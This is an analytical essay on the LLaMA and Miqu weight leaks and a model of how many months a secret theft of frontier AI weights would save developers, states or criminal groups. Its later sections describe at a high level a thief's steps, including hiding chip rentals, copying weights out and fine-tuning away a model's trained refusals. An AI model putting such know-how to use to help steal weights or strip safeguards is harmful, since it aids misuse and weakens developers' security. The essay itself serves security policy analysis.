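In March 2023 the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA appeared on a public message board. In January 2024 the same thing happened to Miqu, a model from the French developer Mistral. Both companies had shared the weights only with selected users. The LLaMA leak gave hobbyists a comparable model about two to five months earlier than they could have lawfully obtained one, and the Miqu leak did so at most about two and a half months earlier. The leading developers gained no time from either leak, because they already had better models.

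### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. *LLaMA* (Azhar, Touvron and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and that the largest was competitive with the best models Google and DeepMind had described. Meta published the code for running the models but kept control of the weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) says that the licence allowed only non-commercial research and that the company would grant access case by case to academics, public bodies, civil-society groups and industry labs.

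About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own code page. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the 4chan post to a Thursday, which would be 2 March, while Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates it to 3 March. The calculations below use 3 March.

The person who leaked LLaMA most likely had approved access, as Futurism points out, and nobody seems to have broken into Meta's systems. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta didn't deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown notices, and at least one copy disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub, but Meta couldn't recall the files people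 had already downloaded.

### Who needed the leak?

| Date in 2023 | Work | Did it need the leak? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | llama.cpp, software for running LLaMA on a laptop | Unclear for its author; yes for most users |
| 11–13 March | Hobbyists run LLaMA 7B on a Raspberry Pi and a phone | Probably |
| 13 March | Alpaca, a version that follows instructions | No |
| 30 March | Vicuna, a chatbot | Probably not |

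The Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp a week after the leak. Its first description says that it "was hacked in an evening" (*llama.cpp*, 2023). Gerganov could work so fast because he had already written code for GPT-J, an older open model with a very similar architecture (Tang, *ggml 101*, 2023).

llama.cpp relies on quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it takes up fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and a 4-bit number only 16. Quantising to 4 bits cut the smallest LLaMA from about 13.5 gigabytes to 4. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) describes running it on a laptop the day llama.cpp came out, and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. Within three days, other people had the smallest model running on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, at ten seconds per token, and on a phone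 at 26 seconds per token.

Gerganov could have written most of the software from Meta's published code, but he needed a copy of the weights to test it, and it is unclear where he got one. Most of the people who then ran LLaMA at home would not have qualified for Meta's programme, so they depended on the leak.

Stanford's researchers did not rely on the leak. They were among the academics Meta wanted to reach, and Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) mentions that they asked Meta for guidance before releasing their own weights. LLaMA could only continue text, and they wanted a model that would follow instructions. They started with 175 examples written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on these examples took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred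 Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Stanford CRFM acknowledges that this test was limited in scale and diversity.

Stanford published Alpaca's weights only as the difference from LLaMA's, according to the European Open Source AI Index, so anyone who wanted to rebuild Alpaca needed a copy of LLaMA. Stanford had not needed the leak to build Alpaca, but the leak gave people outside the approved labs a way to use it.

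Vicuna also came from universities, whose researchers could have applied for access to LLaMA. The team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website. GPT-4 graded both models' answers to 80 questions and gave Vicuna 638 points and ChatGPT 693, so the team reported that Vicuna had 92% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) calls the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and notes that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

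Training Vicuna took eight chips one day, or 192 chip-hours, and cost about $300. Meta had used 135,000 chip-hours, about 700 times as many, to train the LLaMA model that Vicuna was built on. These projects were cheap because Meta had already paid to train the base model.

### The "no moat" memo

On 4 May 2023 the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document which argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting defence against competitors (Patel and Ahmad, 2023, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*). Fortune (2023) identifies the author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, and reports that the document had circulated inside the company since early April.

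Sernau's main evidence was the burst of work on LLaMA. In his view, outsiders with $100 and a 13-billion-parameter model were doing things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He put much of this down to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the numbers in a model's large tables of weights. LoRA leaves a table W as it is and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product is a correction:

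*new weights = W + BA*

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold about 65,500, or 1/256 as many. The programmer Eric Wang used LoRA to repeat Alpaca's training within hours on one gaming graphics card. People could also share the small correction without distributing Meta's weights, and others could add further corrections to it.

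Sernau concluded that cheap, fast work on small models would beat slow work on giant ones, and that Google should publish the weights of some of its small models. He thought Meta was the clear winner, because so many people were improving its design for free.

Patel and Ahmad wrote from the start that they disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they had asked. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in July that he believed it was genuine but rejected its conclusions, though he had not read it in detail (The Verge's *That Google memo about having "no moat" in AI was real* (2023)).

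Some of Sernau's evidence was weak, and he himself called Vicuna's test "suspect". His better evidence came from comparisons in which people judged the answers. In one, the open model from the Open Assistant project won 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%. But these comparisons measured which answer people liked, which is easier to imitate than the ability to solve hard problems. ChatGPT was also no longer OpenAI's best model. Sernau's timeline wrongly dates Vicuna to 19 March, 11 days before the team announced it, and puts Gerganov's laptop software eight days too late.

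Later events count heavily against Sernau's main conclusion. Open-weight developers did not match GPT-4 until Llama 3.1 in July 2024, almost 15 months after the memo became public, and Meta needed a giant training run to do it. No one matched GPT-4 by stacking cheap corrections on a small leaked model. Sernau was right that fine-tuning had become cheap enough for almost anyone, but the capability of the base model still limited what fine-tuning could achieve.

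### How soon did lawful substitutes arrive?

In mid-April 2023 the company Together and its partners took the first step towards a lawful substitute for LLaMA by announcing RedPajama, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens of text that they had gathered by following the recipe in Meta's paper. Together's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) states the aim of retraining the whole LLaMA family under an open licence.

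Another group used the dataset for OpenLLaMA, whose first version came out by 3 May. Willison noted that it had trained on only 200 billion tokens, a fifth as many as the smallest LLaMA, so it was not yet a substitute. These models have better claims:

| Substitute | Date in 2023 | Months after the leak | Evidence of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 5 May | 2.1 | Level with LLaMA 7B on 12 tasks |
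| Falcon-40B | 22–28 May | 2.7 | Above LLaMA 65B on Hugging Face's leaderboard |
| RedPajama 7B | 6 June | 3.1 | Base version behind LLaMA 7B; instruction-tuned version ahead |
| OpenLLaMA 13B | 19 June | 3.5 | Same size as LLaMA 13B, trained on the open copy of its data |
| Llama 2 | July | 4–5 | Meta's own successor |

Setting up a leaked model takes about as long as setting up an openly released one, so a leak saves roughly the time until a comparable open model is released. For someone who wanted a small model, the LLaMA leak saved about two months if MPT-7B was good enough. Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* reports that in tests by MosaicML, which developed MPT-7B, that model and LLaMA 7B each had the best score on six of 12 tasks.

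Together's results suggest a less exact match. *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023) reports that Together's base model scored 4 points below LLaMA 7B and 1.3 points below MPT-7B on HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford. MPT-7B was therefore 2.7 points below LLaMA 7B, and anyone who needed an alternative that scored as high as LLaMA 7B had to wait until June or July. Together's instruction-tuned model beat LLaMA 7B, but the comparison favours Together because LLaMA 7B had not been instruction-tuned.

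How much time the leak saved users of LLaMA 65B, the largest LLaMA model, depends on whether Falcon 40B was an adequate substitute. *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023), published by TII, the institute that built Falcon, relies on a single ranking. If that ranking is a fair guide, the leak put these users less than three months ahead. Otherwise, they would have had to wait for the largest Llama 2 model, and the leak saved them four to five months.

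The saving also varied with who was using the model:

- An approved academic gained only the time Meta would have taken to process an application.
- A hobbyist with a laptop gained two to five months, depending on the quality and size needed.
- A company that respected the licence gained nothing, because it couldn't use LLaMA commercially however it got the files. Its wait ended with MPT-7B, or with Falcon-40B once TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) had removed the fees on 31 May.

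MosaicML trained MPT-7B, a small base model, in 9.5 days on 440 chips for about $200,000. Few of the hobbyists who downloaded LLaMA would ever have spent that much. Without the leak, they would have waited until somebody else paid to train a model they could use, so the leak saved them time rather than money.

These estimates assume that the substitutes would have arrived on the same dates without the leak, which is uncertain. On 11 March Willison was already describing a race to build a fully open equivalent, and excitement over the leaked weights may have sped it up. If so, the substitutes would have arrived later without the leak, and the leak saved more time than the table suggests. But RedPajama and OpenLLaMA followed a recipe that Meta had published on purpose, and MosaicML had spent two years building its training system before making MPT-7B in a few weeks. Meta's paper probably contributed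 more to these models than the leak did.

The software has lasted much longer than the weights. In 2026 Willison wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's effect on models that people run on their own machines. Gerganov had adapted GPT-J and OpenAI's speech-recognition model before LLaMA, so without the leak he would probably have done the same for the first good open model of 2023. The leak may have brought that work forward by a couple of months.

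### Miqu

In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day, according to The Decoder. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked it deliberately, because the company was known for releasing models without announcement.

On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the Miqu leak on an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access (TechBriefly, 2024). Miqu was an old model that Mistral had built from Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. Mensch said pre-training had finished on the day Mistral released its first open model, Mistral 7B (VentureBeat). That was in September 2023, so Miqu was about four months old when it leaked.

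Miqu was still good for a downloadable model. In early tests by hobbyists, it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, on most tasks, and it came second only to GPT-4 on one benchmark. It scored 74 on the MMLU exam, according to XAGI Labs' *Miqu confirmed to be an early Mistral-medium checkpoint*, but that is a digest of online chat and weak evidence for an exact figure. The original GPT-4 had scored 86.4, so claims that Miqu nearly equalled it rested on a few favourable tests.

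The leaked Miqu file was a quantised copy with a watermark. Quantisation made the model easier to run. At 16 bits each, its 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, too much for one of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, but at 4 bits they take up only 35. Quantisation also made the model harder to improve. If the nearest value the compressed format can store is 0.14, for example, weights of 0.137 and 0.143 both become 0.14, and nobody can tell afterwards which was which. Fine-tuning often changes a weight by far less than the distance between two storable values, so rounding would erase the change.

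Hobbyists got around part of this problem. One, using the name 152334H, converted Miqu into what a user quoted by Slashdot called a "good unquantized version". People could fine-tune this version in the usual way, but the conversion couldn't restore the detail that rounding had removed. Another user predicted that fine-tuned versions of Miqu would beat GPT-4 "pretty soon", but Llama 3.1, which Meta trained from scratch at almost six times Miqu's size, caught up with GPT-4 before they did.

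Mistral never licensed the leaked file to the public, which limited its use more than compression did. Hobbyists could ignore the lack of a licence, but a company that built a product on Miqu would have been using Mistral's work without permission, and the watermark might have helped Mistral prove it.

Miqu's lead over lawful alternatives was short. In April 2024 Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B and Meta released Llama 3 70B, which scored about 78 and 80 on MMLU. Both came with full-precision weights and licences that allowed commercial use. Miqu gave hobbyists who wanted the best general model a head start of at most about two and a half months, and none on tasks where it only equalled the Mixtral model already available.

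### How a secret theft would differ

OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after LLaMA leaked. Stealing GPT-4 that day would have saved a government waiting for open weights about 16 months, while downloading LLaMA saved its users two to five months. LLaMA saved much less time because it was well below the frontier, and many developers could produce a model at its level within a few months. Miqu was further behind, since GPT-4 had been out for ten months when Miqu leaked. The formula for time saved gives zero for OpenAI, which had passed the level of both models before they leaked.

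Publicity also affected who gained from the leaks and what the developers knew. Everyone could download LLaMA at once, so nobody gained a lead over other people with an internet connection. Meta knew about the leak within days, and Mistral knew what kind of customer to look for. A thief who keeps quiet is the only outsider with the model, and the developer may not change its security or its plans.

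But a thief who keeps a closed model's weights secret also gets no help from strangers. LLaMA ran on laptops after a week because Meta had published the code, the design resembled that of an older open model, and thousands of people were trying to make it work. That week is therefore a poor estimate of how long such a thief would need to get the model running, even though the thief would probably have far better hardware than a laptop.

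The leaks are least informative about how much a capable rival would gain from stealing a model. Most people who downloaded LLaMA could fine-tune it but could not train a better base model. A developer with its own large cluster could benefit lastingly by building on a stolen model, but the theft would also save it less time, because it could train an equivalent itself. Neither leak showed which effect is larger.

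The leaks are a better guide to what a group without a lab might do, though the evidence on harm is thin. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta that LLaMA would write a message pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Their letter, published by the US Senate (2023), warned of fraud, malware and harassment. The actual misuse it described was people using LLaMA to generate profiles and automate conversations on Tinder. The letter came three months after the leak, which left little time for worse cases to come to light, and LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so the letter is weak evidence of what criminals could do with stolen weights now.

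Miqu leaked after LLaMA, and Mistral's chief executive acknowledged the leak. Bengio and colleagues noted that no theft had been publicly documented up to December 2025. This is compatible with both leaks, because people with authorised access apparently passed the files on. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no theft has taken place, because a thief who wants to keep an advantage has no reason to publish the files.

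## How many months would a theft save under different conditions?

Stealing a model on the day of its release would save up to five months for a developer close behind the frontier, up to ten months for a state with no leading developer, and one to six months for a criminal group that would otherwise have to wait for an open-weight model. The ranges are wide because followers match some models and some skills much faster than others. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks also reveal little about how long a thief working in secret would need to get a frontier model running.

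### Getting a stolen model to work

A thief first needs enough chips to run the model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* repeats a rumour that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. At one byte each, its weights would fill the memory of 125 H100s, leaving no room for the text the model is processing. At $2 per chip-hour, the price used above for DeepSeek's chips, renting 125 of them costs about $180,000 a month. A state can easily afford that, and a criminal group might too, but the group would have to rent the chips without attracting attention.

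Copying the file also takes time, and the date of the theft in the formula is the day the copy is complete. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) says the main challenge in defending weights against crime syndicates and insiders is restricting fast internet connections out of data centres. If such limits let a thief copy only 2 terabytes a month, a 10-terabyte model would take five months to copy, which would cancel out a five-month saving.

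The effect of missing software is harder to quantify. In an online discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, contributors point out that a weight file lists the model's tables of numbers with their sizes and usually their names, which reveals much of the design. The file may not reveal the activation function, a simple formula that the model applies between layers. If the model uses a standard one throughout, a thief could try each candidate and see which works best.

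One contributor guesses that reconstructing the rest could take anything from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the design is new. Even Gemma, Google's open-weight model, took a fair amount of work to get running properly, although its users had a paper and a (faulty) implementation. But the same contributor thinks a thief would probably steal important parts of the code as well. That seems right, because Dean measures a month's most important research secrets in kilobytes, and anyone who can smuggle out terabytes of weights should be able to take some code too.

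The last delay is adapting the model to the thief's purpose. The thief has to fine-tune away any refusals that the developer trained into the model, but filters that run outside the model aren't copied with it. Anthropic says one such filter passes some sensitive questions from Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A thief who wants the model to carry out long tasks also has to give it tools, and a copy taken before the end of post-training needs more work.

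### The assumptions

The time saved by a theft is max(0, L − d − s), where L is the wait for an equal model, d is the delay between release and theft, and s is the set-up time. The table gives values for L and s, and d is minus three, zero or three months. For a state or criminal group, s is only the extra time that a stolen copy needs compared with an open-weight model.

| Thief | Alternative to stealing | L, in months | s, in months |
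|---|---|---|---|
| Developer close behind the frontier | Its own next model | 1–6 | 1–2 |
| State with no leading developer | An open-weight model | 2–10 | 0–2 extra |
| Criminal group | An open-weight model equally good at hacking | 4–7 | 1–3 extra |

The waits are based on measured lags, while the set-up times are assumptions. The developer's range is based on how long Moonshot took to match Claude Fable 5.1 (52 days) and, probably, Claude Mythos Preview (six and a half months), minus two weeks because Moonshot might have had its own model running that long before launch. OpenAI passed Mythos Preview much sooner, so it would be at or below the low end of the range.

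A state has to wait for the weights themselves, which Moonshot published 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out. The ten-month figure comes from private benchmarks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June that the American lead was six to nine months, which is within this range. The state also doesn't depend on one supplier. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight models. Its extra set-up time could be zero if it has also stolen the code and has chips ready.

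For the criminal group, the range is the lag in hacking ability that government testers and Epoch AI found. An Anthropic test quoted by Willison is consistent with that range. Less than six months after Mythos Preview's launch, the open-weight GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials on 100 tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. Using a stolen model instead of an open-weight one adds more set-up time for the group than for the state, because the group has to host a stolen model itself, while hosting companies will run a popular open-weight model for the group.

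### The time saved

The low figures combine the shortest wait with the longest set-up, and the high figures do the reverse. All assume the stolen copy is as good as the released model.

| Thief | Date of theft | Low, in months | High, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Three months before release | 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 | 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 |
| Developer | Release day | 1 − 0 − 2 = −1, so 0 | 6 − 0 − 1 = 5 |
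| Developer | Three months after release | 1 − 3 − 2 = −4, so 0 | 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 |
| State | Three months before release | 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 | 10 + 3 − 0 = 13 |
| State | Release day | 2 − 0 − 2 = 0 | 10 − 0 − 0 = 10 |
| State | Three months after release | 2 − 3 − 2 = −3, so 0 | 10 − 3 − 0 = 7 |
| Criminal group | Three months before release | 4 + 3 − 3 = 4 | 7 + 3 − 1 = 9 |
| Criminal group | Release day | 4 − 0 − 3 = 1 | 7 − 0 − 1 = 6 |
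| Criminal group | Three months after release | 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, so 0 | 7 − 3 − 1 = 3 |

The largest and smallest savings each require several conditions to hold at once. A state that steals a model on release day saves ten months only if it wants the model for something open-weight developers are slow to match and can run the copy as quickly as a downloaded model. If the wait for a comparable open-weight model is six months and the stolen copy takes an extra month to set up, the theft saves five months.

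The criminal group's figures are the most generous, because they are based on the assumption that the group can get the weights and run them. A group that can't find enough chips saves no time.

Counting months also understates the difference between an early theft and a late one. The total advantage grows with the square of the time saved, so the developer gains about two and a half times as much from saving eight months as from saving five.

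### How long developers hold models back

How early a thief can strike depends on how long a finished model stays private:

| Model | Counting from | Counting to | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, on Dario Amodei's dates | Release, June or October 2024 | 2–9 |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 | 4 |
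| Claude Mythos Preview | Use inside Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Launch to selected partners, 7 April 2026 | 1.4 |
| Mythos-class models | Use inside Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | Fable 5's public release, 9 June 2026 | 3.5 |

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company had trained Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier, but he didn't specify which of two versions he meant. The gap between training and release would be two to five months for the June 2024 version and six to nine months for the October 2024 version.

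Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, think competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) predicted that companies would hold models back, because a company whose model speeds up its own research has good reason not to sell it to competitors. But Buck and Anders also expect more secrecy if one company pulls clearly ahead, since it would then feel less pressure to release.

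Governments can lengthen the wait too. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that the US government used export controls to delay Fable 5 and restricted the release of GPT-5.6. The three-month wait in the scenario table is therefore a reasonable middle value. A seven-month hold like GPT-4's would let a thief save four more months, or six to 12 months for the developer.

Delaying a release doesn't automatically make an early theft more valuable, though. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January, and a thief copies it that day and has it running by 1 February. If the developer releases it on 1 March, a rival will match it on 1 July, so the theft saves five months. Now suppose the developer waits until 1 June instead:

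| How the rival reacts to the later release | Rival matches the model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Its work doesn't depend on the release | 1 July | 5 months |
| It loses half of the three months | Mid-August | 6.5 months |
| It loses all three months | 1 October | 8 months |

The rival loses time because it can't train on the outputs of a model it can't use, and it may not know which approach worked. AI Futures Notes list faster research and distillation by competitors among the costs of public release. They advise against delaying release unless the developer also slows its own development and internal use.

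A staged release, where selected partners get the model first, has much the same effect on everyone else. A state that wants help with ordinary programming can often pay an intermediary for access to a released model, so stealing the weights adds less than the table implies. Before general release, it can't do this unless it gets in through a partner.

AI Frontiers concludes that a follower would have to steal internal models to reach the frontier, because by the time a model is public the leader has a more advanced one. That makes security during testing important. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens, which researchers must secure long before anyone uses them. Google described Gemini 2.5 as aligned with the second of five security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation. As Dean summarises them,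 that level corresponds to professional hackers with budgets of up to $10,000, while state-sponsored operations start at the fourth level, with budgets of up to $10 million.

### Distillation and earlier thefts in the baseline

Followers' measured lags already reflect whatever they gained from training on American models' outputs, and perhaps from undiscovered thefts. Buck and Anders note that the gap in capability therefore understates how far behind the followers' own methods are. Without that help, the lag could be much longer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) suggests that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in its chip controls.

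The shorter lag is still the right baseline for a company deciding how well to guard its next model, because a rival that fails to steal the weights will continue to distill the model by querying it. The unaided lag becomes relevant only if someone stops the distillation.

Assume that a complete cut-off would add 2 to 3.5 months, the estimates above for a large developer. The developer's wait then becomes 3 to 9.5 months, and the release-day calculation changes to:

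- low: 3 − 0 − 2 = 1 month, up from 0
- high: 9.5 − 0 − 1 = 8.5 months, up from 5

With the 12 to 24 month lead in Anthropic's scenario for 2028, the same theft would save 10 to 23 months. But that scenario also requires much tighter chip controls, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Beren, who thinks people oversell distillation, would presumably expect a much smaller change. The estimate of 1 to 8.5 months is more believable for now, though even that assumes defences that work completely.

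Earlier thefts could make these estimates too low, depending on which model was stolen. If a rival stole last year's model and still learns from it, that help is part of the baseline for a theft today, because the rival will have it either way. But if the rival matched a model in six months only because it had secretly stolen that model, it would have taken longer without the theft. If it would have taken nine months, stealing the next model on release day would save eight months instead of five. No public evidence shows that this has happened, so we shouldn't add three months to every estimate, but we can't rule it out from the measured lags.

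### Do benchmarks hide a longer lag?

Followers may look closer to the frontier than they are because developers choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 tests for Kimi K3, of which 24 measured vision or work as an agent, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. None covered hacking or very long documents, and the few that involved mathematics did not test it seriously. On FrontierMath, which Moonshot left out, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

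This is a good reason to distrust the low end of the state's range. If the state needs a model for unfamiliar work, the eight to ten months from private benchmarks are a better estimate of its wait. A theft on release day then saves six to ten months. The low figure rises from zero to 8 − 0 − 2 = 6, and the high figure doesn't change. A theft three months after release saves three to seven months.

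But the longer wait doesn't apply to a thief who wants a model for building websites, because K3 was at the frontier on that task. The time a theft saves depends on the lag on the thief's own task, even if the follower is much further behind on everything else.

The same article gives two other reasons why benchmarks understate the gap, but neither adds much to the time a theft would save. First, benchmarks ignore how efficiently a model uses chips. That matters in a race between countries, but a thief with few chips would also struggle to run many copies of a very large stolen model. Second, American developers test their models for safety more thoroughly, which could add a month to the real gap. This testing happens before release, so the figures for unreleased models already include that month.

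### When a month is worth more

A month's head start could matter far more if AI models greatly speed up AI research. Dean expects an advantage in research speed to compound. In the scenario, China trails by about six months before stealing an American model in early 2027. Buck and Anders similarly argue that having information two months out of date is a bigger disadvantage when the field moves faster.

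The reply is that a faster pace changes what the thief can do with the months saved, but not how many months it saves at the stolen model's level. Take the developer that saves five months by stealing a model on release day. If the model makes its research k times as fast, the earlier calculation for research speed-ups puts it ahead of its old schedule by:

*lasting lead = 5 − 5/k months*

| Research speed with the stolen model | Lasting lead | Ordinary research in that time |
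|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times normal | 0.8 months | 1 month |
| Twice normal | 2.5 months | 5 months |
| Five times normal | 4 months | 20 months |

The last column converts the lead into months of work at the normal pace. The bottom row is an upper limit for a Chinese developer that is short of chips because of export controls.

This could reverse the ranking of the thieves by months saved. A state or criminal group without a lab has no AI research to speed up, so its gain ends when an equally capable open-weight model arrives. The developer may save fewer months than the state on release day, but only the developer could still be ahead of schedule a year later.
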